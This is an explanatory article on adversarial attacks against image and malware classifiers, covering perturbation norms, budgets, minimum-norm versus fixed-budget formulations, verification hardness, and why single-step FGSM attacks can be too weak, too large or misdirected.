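# Single-step and iterative adversarial attacks, and whether the perturbation must be minimal

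## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, usually written δ. The standard illustration comes from image recognition. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter use a photograph of a pig that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a pattern of noise scaled by 0.005, the network labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

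A single-step attack computes a direction once and moves the input once, while an iterative attack makes many small moves and recomputes the direction after each. Many attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, but researchers disagree about whether the perturbation must be minimal, or even small, for an attack to be meaningful.

Part of that disagreement comes from how "adversarial example" is defined. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, use the term for any input that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses it only for a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation. The wider definition is more useful for discussing whether the change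 must be small, because it leaves that question open.

### Classifiers, scores and the margin

A classifier is a function that takes an input, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a label from a fixed set. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, giving its brightness, and a colour image has three. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the common convention of scaling each of these numbers to lie between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). For a spam filter, the numbers might instead record which words a message contains.

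To label an input, a neural network computes a score for every class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest number. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture of a pig the scores 6 for pig, 4 for dog and 1 for airliner. Softmax converts these to about 88%, 12% and 0.6%, so the label is "pig".

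The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 6 − 4 = 2. The classifier is right when the margin is positive. If an attacker alters the picture so that the scores become 3, 2 and 5, the margin falls to 3 − 5 = −2 and the classifier labels the picture "airliner". Inputs with a margin of zero lie on the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels.

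A single score is enough when there are only two classes. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes attacks on detectors that use a single score to identify malicious PDF files. The detector computes a score g(x) for each file x and flags the file as malicious if the score is zero or higher. The decision boundary is the set of files where g(x) = 0, and an attacker evades the detector by pushing g(x) below zero.

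### The loss and its gradient

Training a network requires a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is on a given example. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Before the attack, the network gives "pig" a probability of 88%, so the loss is about 0.13. After the attack, the probability falls to about 11% and the loss rises to about 2.2.

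A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss while leaving the input unchanged. As Mądry and colleagues explain, an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry for every number in the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also computes this gradient efficiently.

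Suppose an input has four numbers and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is (3, −5, 1, 0). The loss rises when the first number goes up or the second goes down, and the fourth has no effect. An attacker who adds δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) raises the loss by roughly 3 × 0.03 + (−5) × (−0.04) = 0.29. Reversing the signs of δ would lower the loss by about the same amount and make the correct classification more secure. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters at least as much as its size, which is why random noise is a poor attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction, because the changes that raise the loss and those that lower it tend to cancel.

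That calculation is exact for the score of a linear classifier, because the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and its gradient is the same everywhere. For a neural network the calculation is only approximate, because the gradient changes from one input to the next and is a reliable guide only near the point where the attacker computed it.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. An attack made with full access, including the architecture and weights, is called a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that full access is a strong assumption, but says the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case.

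A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model is built but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change as the input changes. The label alone can also be enough, and according to NIST, recent label-only methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. They often work there too, a property researchers call transfer.

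Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who knows which features a detector uses and what type of classifier it is, but not its weights or training data. The attacker gathers similar data, labels it by querying the detector if possible, and trains a substitute classifier on it.

Attackers also differ in what counts as success. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the model must return one particular wrong label that the attacker has chosen in advance, "airliner" and not merely "something other than pig". Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported results for a target picked at random, for the easiest target and for the most difficult one. For a detector with two classes the distinction disappears, since there is only one wrong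 label to aim at. (Older security papers use "targeted" in another sense, for attacks on particular inputs or users, and Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey, speak of "error-specific" and "error-generic" attacks to avoid the confusion.)

### Four ways to measure a change

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how one measures it. Researchers mostly use norms, which turn a list of changes into a single size. The four common norms give the following sizes for the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0).

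- L0 counts the entries that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

L1 and L2 are given by the formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p = 1 and p = 2, and L∞ is its limit as p grows to infinity. L0 is not strictly a norm, although it is usually called one, because doubling every change does not change its value. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 if any of its three colour values changed, while others count each changed value separately.

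The measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Here is the small perturbation from above, placed in such an image, next to two others:

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers change, by 0.03 and −0.04 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| One number goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 3,072 numbers change by 0.031 | 3,072 | 95 | 1.7 | 0.031 |

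The change to the whole image is the smallest of the three by L∞ and the largest by every other measure. An attacker who must keep L∞ low will therefore make a faint change across the whole image, while one who must keep L0 low will change a few pixels heavily. Biggio and Roli describe the typical result of an L2 or L∞ limit as a slight blurring of the image, and that of an L1 limit as scattered specks, like salt and pepper.

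Outside images, the natural measure of a perturbation's size often depends on the attacker's situation. A spammer may care how many words must change. Someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, so Biggio and colleagues only allowed the corresponding features to increase.

### Budgets

Many attacks fix a maximum perturbation size in advance, called the budget and written ε. The attacker may use any perturbation whose norm does not exceed ε. A common L∞ budget in image research is 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 3% of the full range, lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, since the result must still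 be a valid image.

A budget means little without its norm and scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 in one demonstration and described it as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. That bit would be about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the network they attacked first converts images to a different scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed 0.25. This is much larger than 8/255, but they defended it by arguing that pixels in these images are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits easily. Interpreting an L2 budget also requires knowing the image size, because the same faint change to every pixel has a larger L2 size in a larger image.

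Goodfellow and colleagues explain that, in a linear classifier, changing each number in the input by only eight brightness levels can do harm because the small effects add up. If an input has n numbers, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction helps, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift grows with n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation remains ε. With weights of average magnitude 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score shifts by about 1 for a 32-by-32 colour image and by about 47 for a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers.

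### Two origins

The study of such attacks began with spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. The spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost set of changes that makes the filter pass the message. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter and showed how to find low-cost evasions of linear filters using only the labels they return for queried messages. Both papers minimised the cost of the changes to the attacker, not how noticeable they were. Every change to a sales pitch makes it a little less persuasive, and removing the product's name presumably hurts more than removing most other words.

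For some years, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study in which the most aggressive attack the researchers could devise got only 0.025% of malicious PDFs past a nonlinear detector. Biggio's group suspected that the attack was at fault and tried following the gradient of the detector's score, which worked on both linear and nonlinear detectors. Against a linear detector, according to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords to a file was enough. The attack set a maximum distance from the original file and pushed the score as far towards "legitimate" as it could within that distance, rather than looking for the smallest change that would evade detection. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that a defender could shift the threshold slightly to stop a file that only just crossed the boundary.

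In the same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the phenomenon by a different route. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible. NIST credits them with coining the term "adversarial examples", and their result brought the subject to wide attention.

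Szegedy's group wanted to know how unstable a network is, so the natural thing to report was the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The security researchers wanted to know how an attacker gets past a detector, and an attacker who can make larger changes has no obvious reason to stop at the decision boundary. Biggio and Roli say this difference in purpose led to what they regard as the field's main misconception about evasion, the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed.

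## What does it mean to require the smallest perturbation?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the search for the smallest change as an optimisation problem, and later minimum-norm attacks solve nearly the same one. Given an input x and a wrong label t, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ with the smallest norm such that

- the model gives x + δ the label t, and
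- x + δ is still a valid input, which for an image means that every number stays between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the perturbation's size in the L2 norm and aimed for a chosen label. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) allow the L0, L1, L2 or L∞ norm and accept any wrong label. The minimal distance of an input x is the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

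"Wrong" can mean different from the correct label or different from the model's original answer. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) only requires the model's answer to change. The two definitions give different minimal distances for inputs that the model already misclassifies. If wrong means different from the correct label, the minimal distance for these inputs is zero, so a classifier with 80% accuracy has a minimal distance of zero on 20% of its inputs.

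### A linear example

A classifier that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, might compute the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and answer "yes" when the score is positive. At x = (1, 1) the score is 5, so an attacker must lower it by at least 5 to change the answer. Lowering x₁ by 1 reduces the score by 3, and lowering x₂ by 1 reduces it by 4.

Under L2, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary points directly opposite the weights (3, 4). The perturbation (−0.6, −0.8) changes the score by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5 and has length 1. Under L∞, only the largest change counts, so an attacker who lowers one number can lower the other by the same amount without making the perturbation larger. Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the perturbation's size whichever number it is applied to, so changing only x₂, which has the larger weight, lowers the score most.

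| Norm | Most that a perturbation of size 1 can move the score | Smallest successful δ | Minimal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 5/5 = 1 |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−5/7, −5/7) | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| L1 | 4 | (0, −5/4) | 5/4 = 1.25 |

Each solution is the smallest only under its own norm. The L1 solution has an L2 length of 1.25, a quarter longer than the L2 solution. The L2 solution changes x₂ by 0.8, while the L∞ solution changes no coordinate by more than 0.71.

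The second column of the table contains the dual norm of the weights, and the minimal distance is always the score's magnitude divided by that norm. By Hölder's inequality, for weights w and a perturbation δ, the change in the score, w·δ, has magnitude at most ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. (L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are each other's.) The attacker needs w·δ = −f(x), so ‖δ‖ₚ must be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. The perturbations in the table reach that bound exactly, so no smaller perturbation can work.

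*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the same formula to estimate distances in neural networks, with the gradient in place of the weights.

With more than two classes, the attacker computes the distance to each wrong class and takes the shortest. The nearest class isn't always the one with the second-highest score. The pig picture in the earlier example scored 6 for pig, 4 for dog and 1 for airliner. Suppose a perturbation of size 1 can close the gap between pig and dog by at most 1 point, but the gap between pig and airliner by up to 5. Then "dog" is at distance 2 and "airliner" is at distance 1.

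The requirement that x + δ be a valid input can also change the smallest perturbation. If x₁ and x₂ must both stay between 0 and 1, the L1 solution in the table is invalid because it lowers x₂ from 1 to −0.25. The attacker's best option is then to lower x₂ to 0, which leaves a score of 1, and lower x₁ by 1/3 to bring the score to 0. This raises the minimal L1 distance from 1.25 to about 1.33. There may also be no solution. If the classifier's constant were +1 instead of −2, every valid input would have a positive score, so no valid perturbation could change the answer.

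### Why a penalty replaces the label condition

A label is all or nothing. As the attacker moves the input, the label stays the same until the input crosses the boundary, so on the way there it gives no hint of which direction is better. Carlini and Wagner call the label condition "highly non-linear" and say that existing algorithms have difficulty with it directly. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with something that changes gradually. They minimised

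c × ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t),

still requiring a valid image. The loss here measures how far the model is from answering t, so the attacker wants it low. The constant c is the price of size.

In the linear example, with L2 size and the two-class cross-entropy loss, a price of 3.5 gives a perturbation of length 0.83, which leaves the score at 0.85 and fails. A price of 1.5 gives one of length 1.17, which works but is larger than it has to be. A price of 2.5 gives exactly 1. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly and looks for the largest c that still produces the wrong label. (The paper speaks of the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss.)

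Carlini and Wagner put c on the loss term, and they prefer a penalty that drops to zero as soon as the attack succeeds. For the linear classifier, such a penalty is c × max(0, f(x + δ)). If c is below 1/5, removing all 5 points of score reduces the penalty by less than the perturbation adds to the objective, so the best choice is δ = 0. For any c above 1/5, the solution is exactly the minimal perturbation, because moving past the boundary makes the perturbation larger without reducing the penalty further.

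They describe the penalised and constrained problems as equivalent, in the sense that some c makes the optimal solutions match. Szegedy and colleagues made a weaker claim about their own version, that it is exact for convex losses (those whose graph never curves downwards) and an approximation for neural networks. With a non-convex loss, lowering c can make the best perturbation jump from too small to work to larger than necessary, skipping the minimum in between. Even where the optimal solutions match, gradient descent may not find them.

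### The fixed-budget problem

Many attacks fix a budget ε for the size of the perturbation instead of minimising it. They look for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss on the correct label, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and a valid input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes this maximisation the inner part of a training problem, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights to keep the worst loss low. If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can fool the network.

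A successful perturbation exists within the budget exactly when the minimal distance is at most ε. In that case the minimal perturbation fits within the budget, and conversely, if any perturbation within the budget works, the smallest one that works is no larger. In the linear example, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower the score to 5 − 5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1, the minimal distance.

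This carries over to the maximisation only if the attacker maximises the right quantity. With three classes, an input whose correct class gets 34% and whose other classes get 33% each is classified correctly with a cross-entropy loss of 1.08, while an input whose correct class gets 49% and another class 51% is misclassified with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who found the highest possible cross-entropy could therefore end up with a correctly classified input even though another perturbation within the budget would have caused a misclassification. Maximising the negative of the margin avoids this, because its highest value is zero or more exactly when some perturbation within the budget works.

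The equivalence gives a practical way to turn one problem into the other. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given radius or proves that there is none. They began with a known adversarial example, so the minimal distance had to lie between zero and that example's distance. They then repeatedly tested a radius within this range and discarded the part that the result ruled out, until the range was narrower than 0.001. Starting from an example at distance 0.042, halving the range six times is enough. The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses a similar idea inside a gradient search, raising ε while the current perturbation fails and lowering it once it succeeds.

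The robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose minimal distance is greater than ε. Suppose five test images have minimal L∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2. With no attack, the model classifies four of the five correctly, or 80%. At a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, only two images have a larger minimal distance, so the robust accuracy is 40%. At 0.1 it is 20%. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve. Croce and Hein consider it an advantage that a single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the robust accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget attack must be rerun for each one.

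That argument assumes the true minimal distance is known. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.05, the minimum is 0.05 or less. Scionis and colleagues point out that each distance an attack returns is an upper bound, so the measured curve can lie above the true one and make the model look more robust than it is.

Solving either problem shows whether an attack can succeed, but the solutions generally differ. In the linear example with an L2 budget of 1.2, the fixed-budget attacker chooses (−0.72, −0.96), which lowers the score to −1. The minimum-norm attacker stops at a score of 0.

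### Ties, overshoot and rival minima

A score of exactly 0 is a tie, and whether a tie counts as success affects whether a minimum exists. If the attacker must get strictly past the boundary, the linear example has no smallest successful perturbation, because a slightly smaller one always succeeds too. Croce and Hein count ties as successes in their definition, which puts the minimum on the boundary. In software, the wrong answer must still be unambiguous, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the perturbation they found by 1.02. In the linear example, this gives a perturbation of length 1.02 and a score of −0.1.

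Image files cause a related problem because they store brightness in whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner computed perturbations as if any value were allowed, then rounded the resulting pixel values. The perturbations were small enough that rounding could undo them. When it did, they searched nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests.

There can also be several minima. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) illustrates the L2 minimum as the point where a ball centred on the input touches the decision boundary. As the ball grows, it may first touch the boundary in two places at once. Under L1 the "ball" is a diamond, and a whole flat side can meet the boundary. With the score 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 at (1, 1), the attacker again has to lower the score by 5. Any split of a 1.25 reduction between the two numbers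 does this with the same L1 size. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the minimiser might not be unique and simply picked one.

A search can also stop at a perturbation that is smaller than all nearby ones, even though a much smaller one exists in another direction. Carlini and colleagues saw this on a very small network. In many instances, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best perturbation from an iterative attack. In the worst cases, gradient descent started by moving away from the true minimum.

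### Why no fast method is known for the exact minimum

Most hardness results concern networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy under L1 or L∞. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), these are the only p-norms that lead to linear constraints. The problem is hard because a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states.

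Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve a huge range of other problems quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false conditions, at least one of which must hold. The network has one input per variable, held close to 0 or 1, and a small group of ReLUs for each clause that outputs roughly 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. A final node adds up these outputs. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause, so a fast method for checking what the network can output would also solve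 the puzzle quickly.

Building on that proof, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that the fixed-budget problem is also NP-hard when each number in the input has its own upper and lower limit, as under an L∞ budget. Switching between the two formulations does not avoid the difficulty, because a fast method for computing minimal distances would also determine whether an adversarial example exists within ε.

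Even approximating the smallest perturbation can be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered algorithms that return a radius guaranteed to contain no adversarial examples. They proved that, under the L1 norm, no fast algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons, unless every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP). For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

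All of these are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make the problem easy in general. The construction encodes puzzles that are either fully solvable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied. Both the gap between these two cases and the combined effect of the noise grow with the number of clauses, so noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 almost never changes the right answer. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify. In practice, though, Carlini and colleagues used a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons to get proven minima.

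### How small must the minimal distance be?

One can bound the minimal distance without computing it, and the linear rule gives a first estimate. If a linear classifier has n random weights of typical size 1, its score on an input x is typically about ‖x‖, the L2 length of the input, and the L2 norm of its weights is about √n. Dividing the score by the norm gives a minimal distance of about ‖x‖/√n. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, n = 150,528, so the distance is about 0.26% of the image's L2 length.

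*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves a bound of the same order for convolutional networks. For any fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in magnitude, a single gradient step of constant L2 length changes the network's yes-or-no answer with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are also well away from zero, ‖x‖ is of order √n, so the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√n. The paper describes this distance as essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of that size.

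The probability is over the random weights of an untrained network. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, layers whose width does not grow much from one to the next, an image with enough positions, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. The paper conjectures that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

The argument uses the linear rule with a safety margin. With high probability, the score at the input is at most some constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If an attacker follows the gradient downhill over that distance, the slope is always at least 2C/3, so the score falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. A more technical version of the same reasoning shows that one straight step is enough.

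The theorem does not cover trained networks, but some measured distances are on a similar scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 size of each perturbation they found by the L2 length of the image. For GoogLeNet, a trained ImageNet classifier, the average was 0.19%, compared with 0.26% for 1/√n. On CIFAR-10, whose colour images are 32 by 32 pixels, two networks averaged 2.3% and 3.0%, compared with 1.8%. The theorem does not specify its constant, so the close match may be partly luck. On MNIST the averages were 11% and 20%, several times the 3.6% given by 1/√n, but most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so these images do not meet the theorem's condition that most entries be well away from zero.

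## Why can a single perturbation be too weak or too large?

The best-known single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The attacker picks an L∞ budget ε, and the method returns one perturbation of that size. The attack can fail because ε is too small or too large for the image, or because the perturbation points in the wrong direction. Changing ε helps only in the first case.

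### Deriving the method

An attacker who knows the loss L at an input x, and its gradient g there, can approximate the loss nearby by its tangent:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

L(x) is fixed, so the attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. These limits apply to each number separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately too. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|. The solution is therefore

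δ = ε · sign(g),

where sign turns every positive entry into 1 and every negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros alone. The tangent predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the dual norm for an L∞ budget.

The earlier example had the gradient (3, −5, 1, 0), and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) raised the loss by about 0.29. With ε = 0.04, FGSM gives (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, 0), which has the same L∞ size and a predicted rise of 0.36. The attacker clips any pixel that would leave the valid range. Under the tangent approximation, the clipped perturbation still has the largest predicted rise of any allowed perturbation, because the limits apply to each pixel separately.

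Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a perturbation proportional to the gradient itself. The sign version discards the gradient's magnitudes, so a pixel with a slope of 0.001 changes as much as one with a slope of 5. Under L∞, changing the low-slope pixel that much uses no extra budget, because only the largest change counts.

### Speed and the linearity hypothesis

FGSM needs one run of backpropagation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed both FGSM and the repeated optimisation that Szegedy's group used on a 2015 laptop. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, FGSM took 20 milliseconds per image and the older method more than 4 seconds. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the times were 180 milliseconds and more than 50 seconds.

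Goodfellow and colleagues wanted this speed for adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples that have to be recomputed as its weights change. They were not trying to find the smallest perturbation. In their account of earlier attacks, Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be "fast, rather than optimal".

The method also illustrated Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Many researchers had suspected extreme nonlinearity instead. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks from parts that behave linearly, since these are easier to train. If they were right, a perturbation computed as though the network were linear should cause many errors.

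FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed one digit with varying ε, the scores from this kind of network followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. They concluded that the perturbation's direction matters most and that almost any sufficiently large ε works if the direction is right.

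Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear approximation behind FGSM. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and they computed every point where a straight line crosses from one region to another. The line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope, so they also compared gradients. Along the line, the gradient differed from the one at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the linear approximation was poor.

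This is compatible with an earlier result by Carlini and Wagner that seems to contradict it. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 images to an adversarial example made by their own attack, and the target class's score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But a gradient has thousands of entries, and most of them can change without affecting the slope along one particular line. A correlation of 0.9 also allows considerable curvature. For example, the curve t² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line. The success of FGSM therefore shows that the signs of the gradient are often a useful guide some distance from the image, but not that the network is linear there.

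### The wrong size

The linear classifier from the previous section, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, gives the input (1, 1) a score of 5. FGSM lowers both coordinates by ε, so the score becomes 5 − 7ε. No other perturbation of the same L∞ size lowers the score further, but ε can still be too small or too large. With ε = 0.5, the score falls to 1.5 and the classification stays the same. With ε = 1, the score falls to −2, well past the boundary, although any ε above 5/7 ≈ 0.71 would have been enough.

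Neither outcome is an error in the fixed-budget problem. At ε = 0.5 no allowed perturbation works, and at ε = 1 the attacker wanted the lowest score possible. The step is too weak or too large only compared with the minimal distance, which FGSM does not estimate because the attacker must supply ε.

A single ε for a whole dataset therefore suits few of the images. The five test images in the earlier example had minimal distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2. Even with perfect directions, a step of 0.02 fails on two of them. A step of 0.2 works on all five, but it is 20 times the minimal distance for the second image.

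When the classifier is nonlinear, a step can also be too large to succeed. Suppose the score along the FGSM direction is 1 − 3ε + 2ε², and the attack succeeds when the score is negative. This happens only between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, so a step of 0.6 succeeds, but a step of 1.2 gives a score of 0.28 and fails.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) found this in networks trained on single-step adversarial examples. Such training can go well for many epochs (passes through the training data) before it collapses, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against FGSM climbs towards 100%, while accuracy against an iterative attack with the same budget drops to 0%.

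Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They took images that the network classified correctly both without a perturbation and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along the step. The share of these images misclassified at some point in between began to rise in the 22nd epoch, just as accuracy against the iterative attack fell. Accuracy recovered when that share dropped back, but both problems returned for good after the 72nd epoch. The training examples had all come from the end of the step, so the network had learned to classify images correctly there but not at the points before it.

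*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same reversal. Longer FGSM steps fooled the network more often than shorter ones before the collapse, but less often afterwards. In two snapshots taken between these stages, no step of any length along the FGSM direction fooled the network.

### The wrong direction

A simple curved classifier shows how every step length can fail. Its score is

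f(x) = 1 − x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₂²,

the input is (0, 0), where the score is 1, and the attacker wants to bring it to zero or below. (The example sets no limits on valid inputs.) At the input, the slope is −1 in x₁ and −0.1 in x₂, so FGSM raises both numbers by ε. The tangent predicts a score of 1 − 1.1ε, which would reach zero at ε ≈ 0.91. The actual score is 1 − 1.1ε + ε². Its lowest value, at ε = 0.55, is about 0.70, so the attack fails for every ε. At ε = 1.25 the score has risen to 1.1875, and the attack has made the original answer more secure.

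The gradient at the input does not reflect the x₂² term, because that term's slope is zero there. Raising x₂ lowers the score only until x₂ = 0.05, and then raises it. The perturbation (1, 0.05) succeeds, bringing the score to −0.0025. With a budget of 1.25, the best perturbation is (1.25, 0.05), which gives about −0.25. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) makes a similar criticism of FGSM, that a step of fixed size cannot sufficiently explore the perturbations within the budget. In two dimensions, an L∞ budget allows a square of possible perturbations. FGSM tries one corner of the square, but the best point in this example is on a side.

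FGSM fails here partly because it uses only the sign of each slope. The slope in x₂ is a tenth of the slope in x₁, yet FGSM moves both numbers equally far. A step along the plain gradient, (1, 0.1), brings the score exactly to zero. But the plain gradient can fail in the same way. If the score is 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 3x₂², both slopes are equal at the start, so the gradient and its sign point in the same direction. The score along that direction never falls below 2/3.

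Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured how far single steps go astray on ImageNet classifiers. They used a variant of FGSM that moves towards the class the network considers least likely, with an L∞ budget of 16/256. Against a standard Inception v3 network, the step reached on average only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. Against a version trained on single-step adversarial examples, it reached 7%. (The paper says the step gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats the lower figure as the worse one.)

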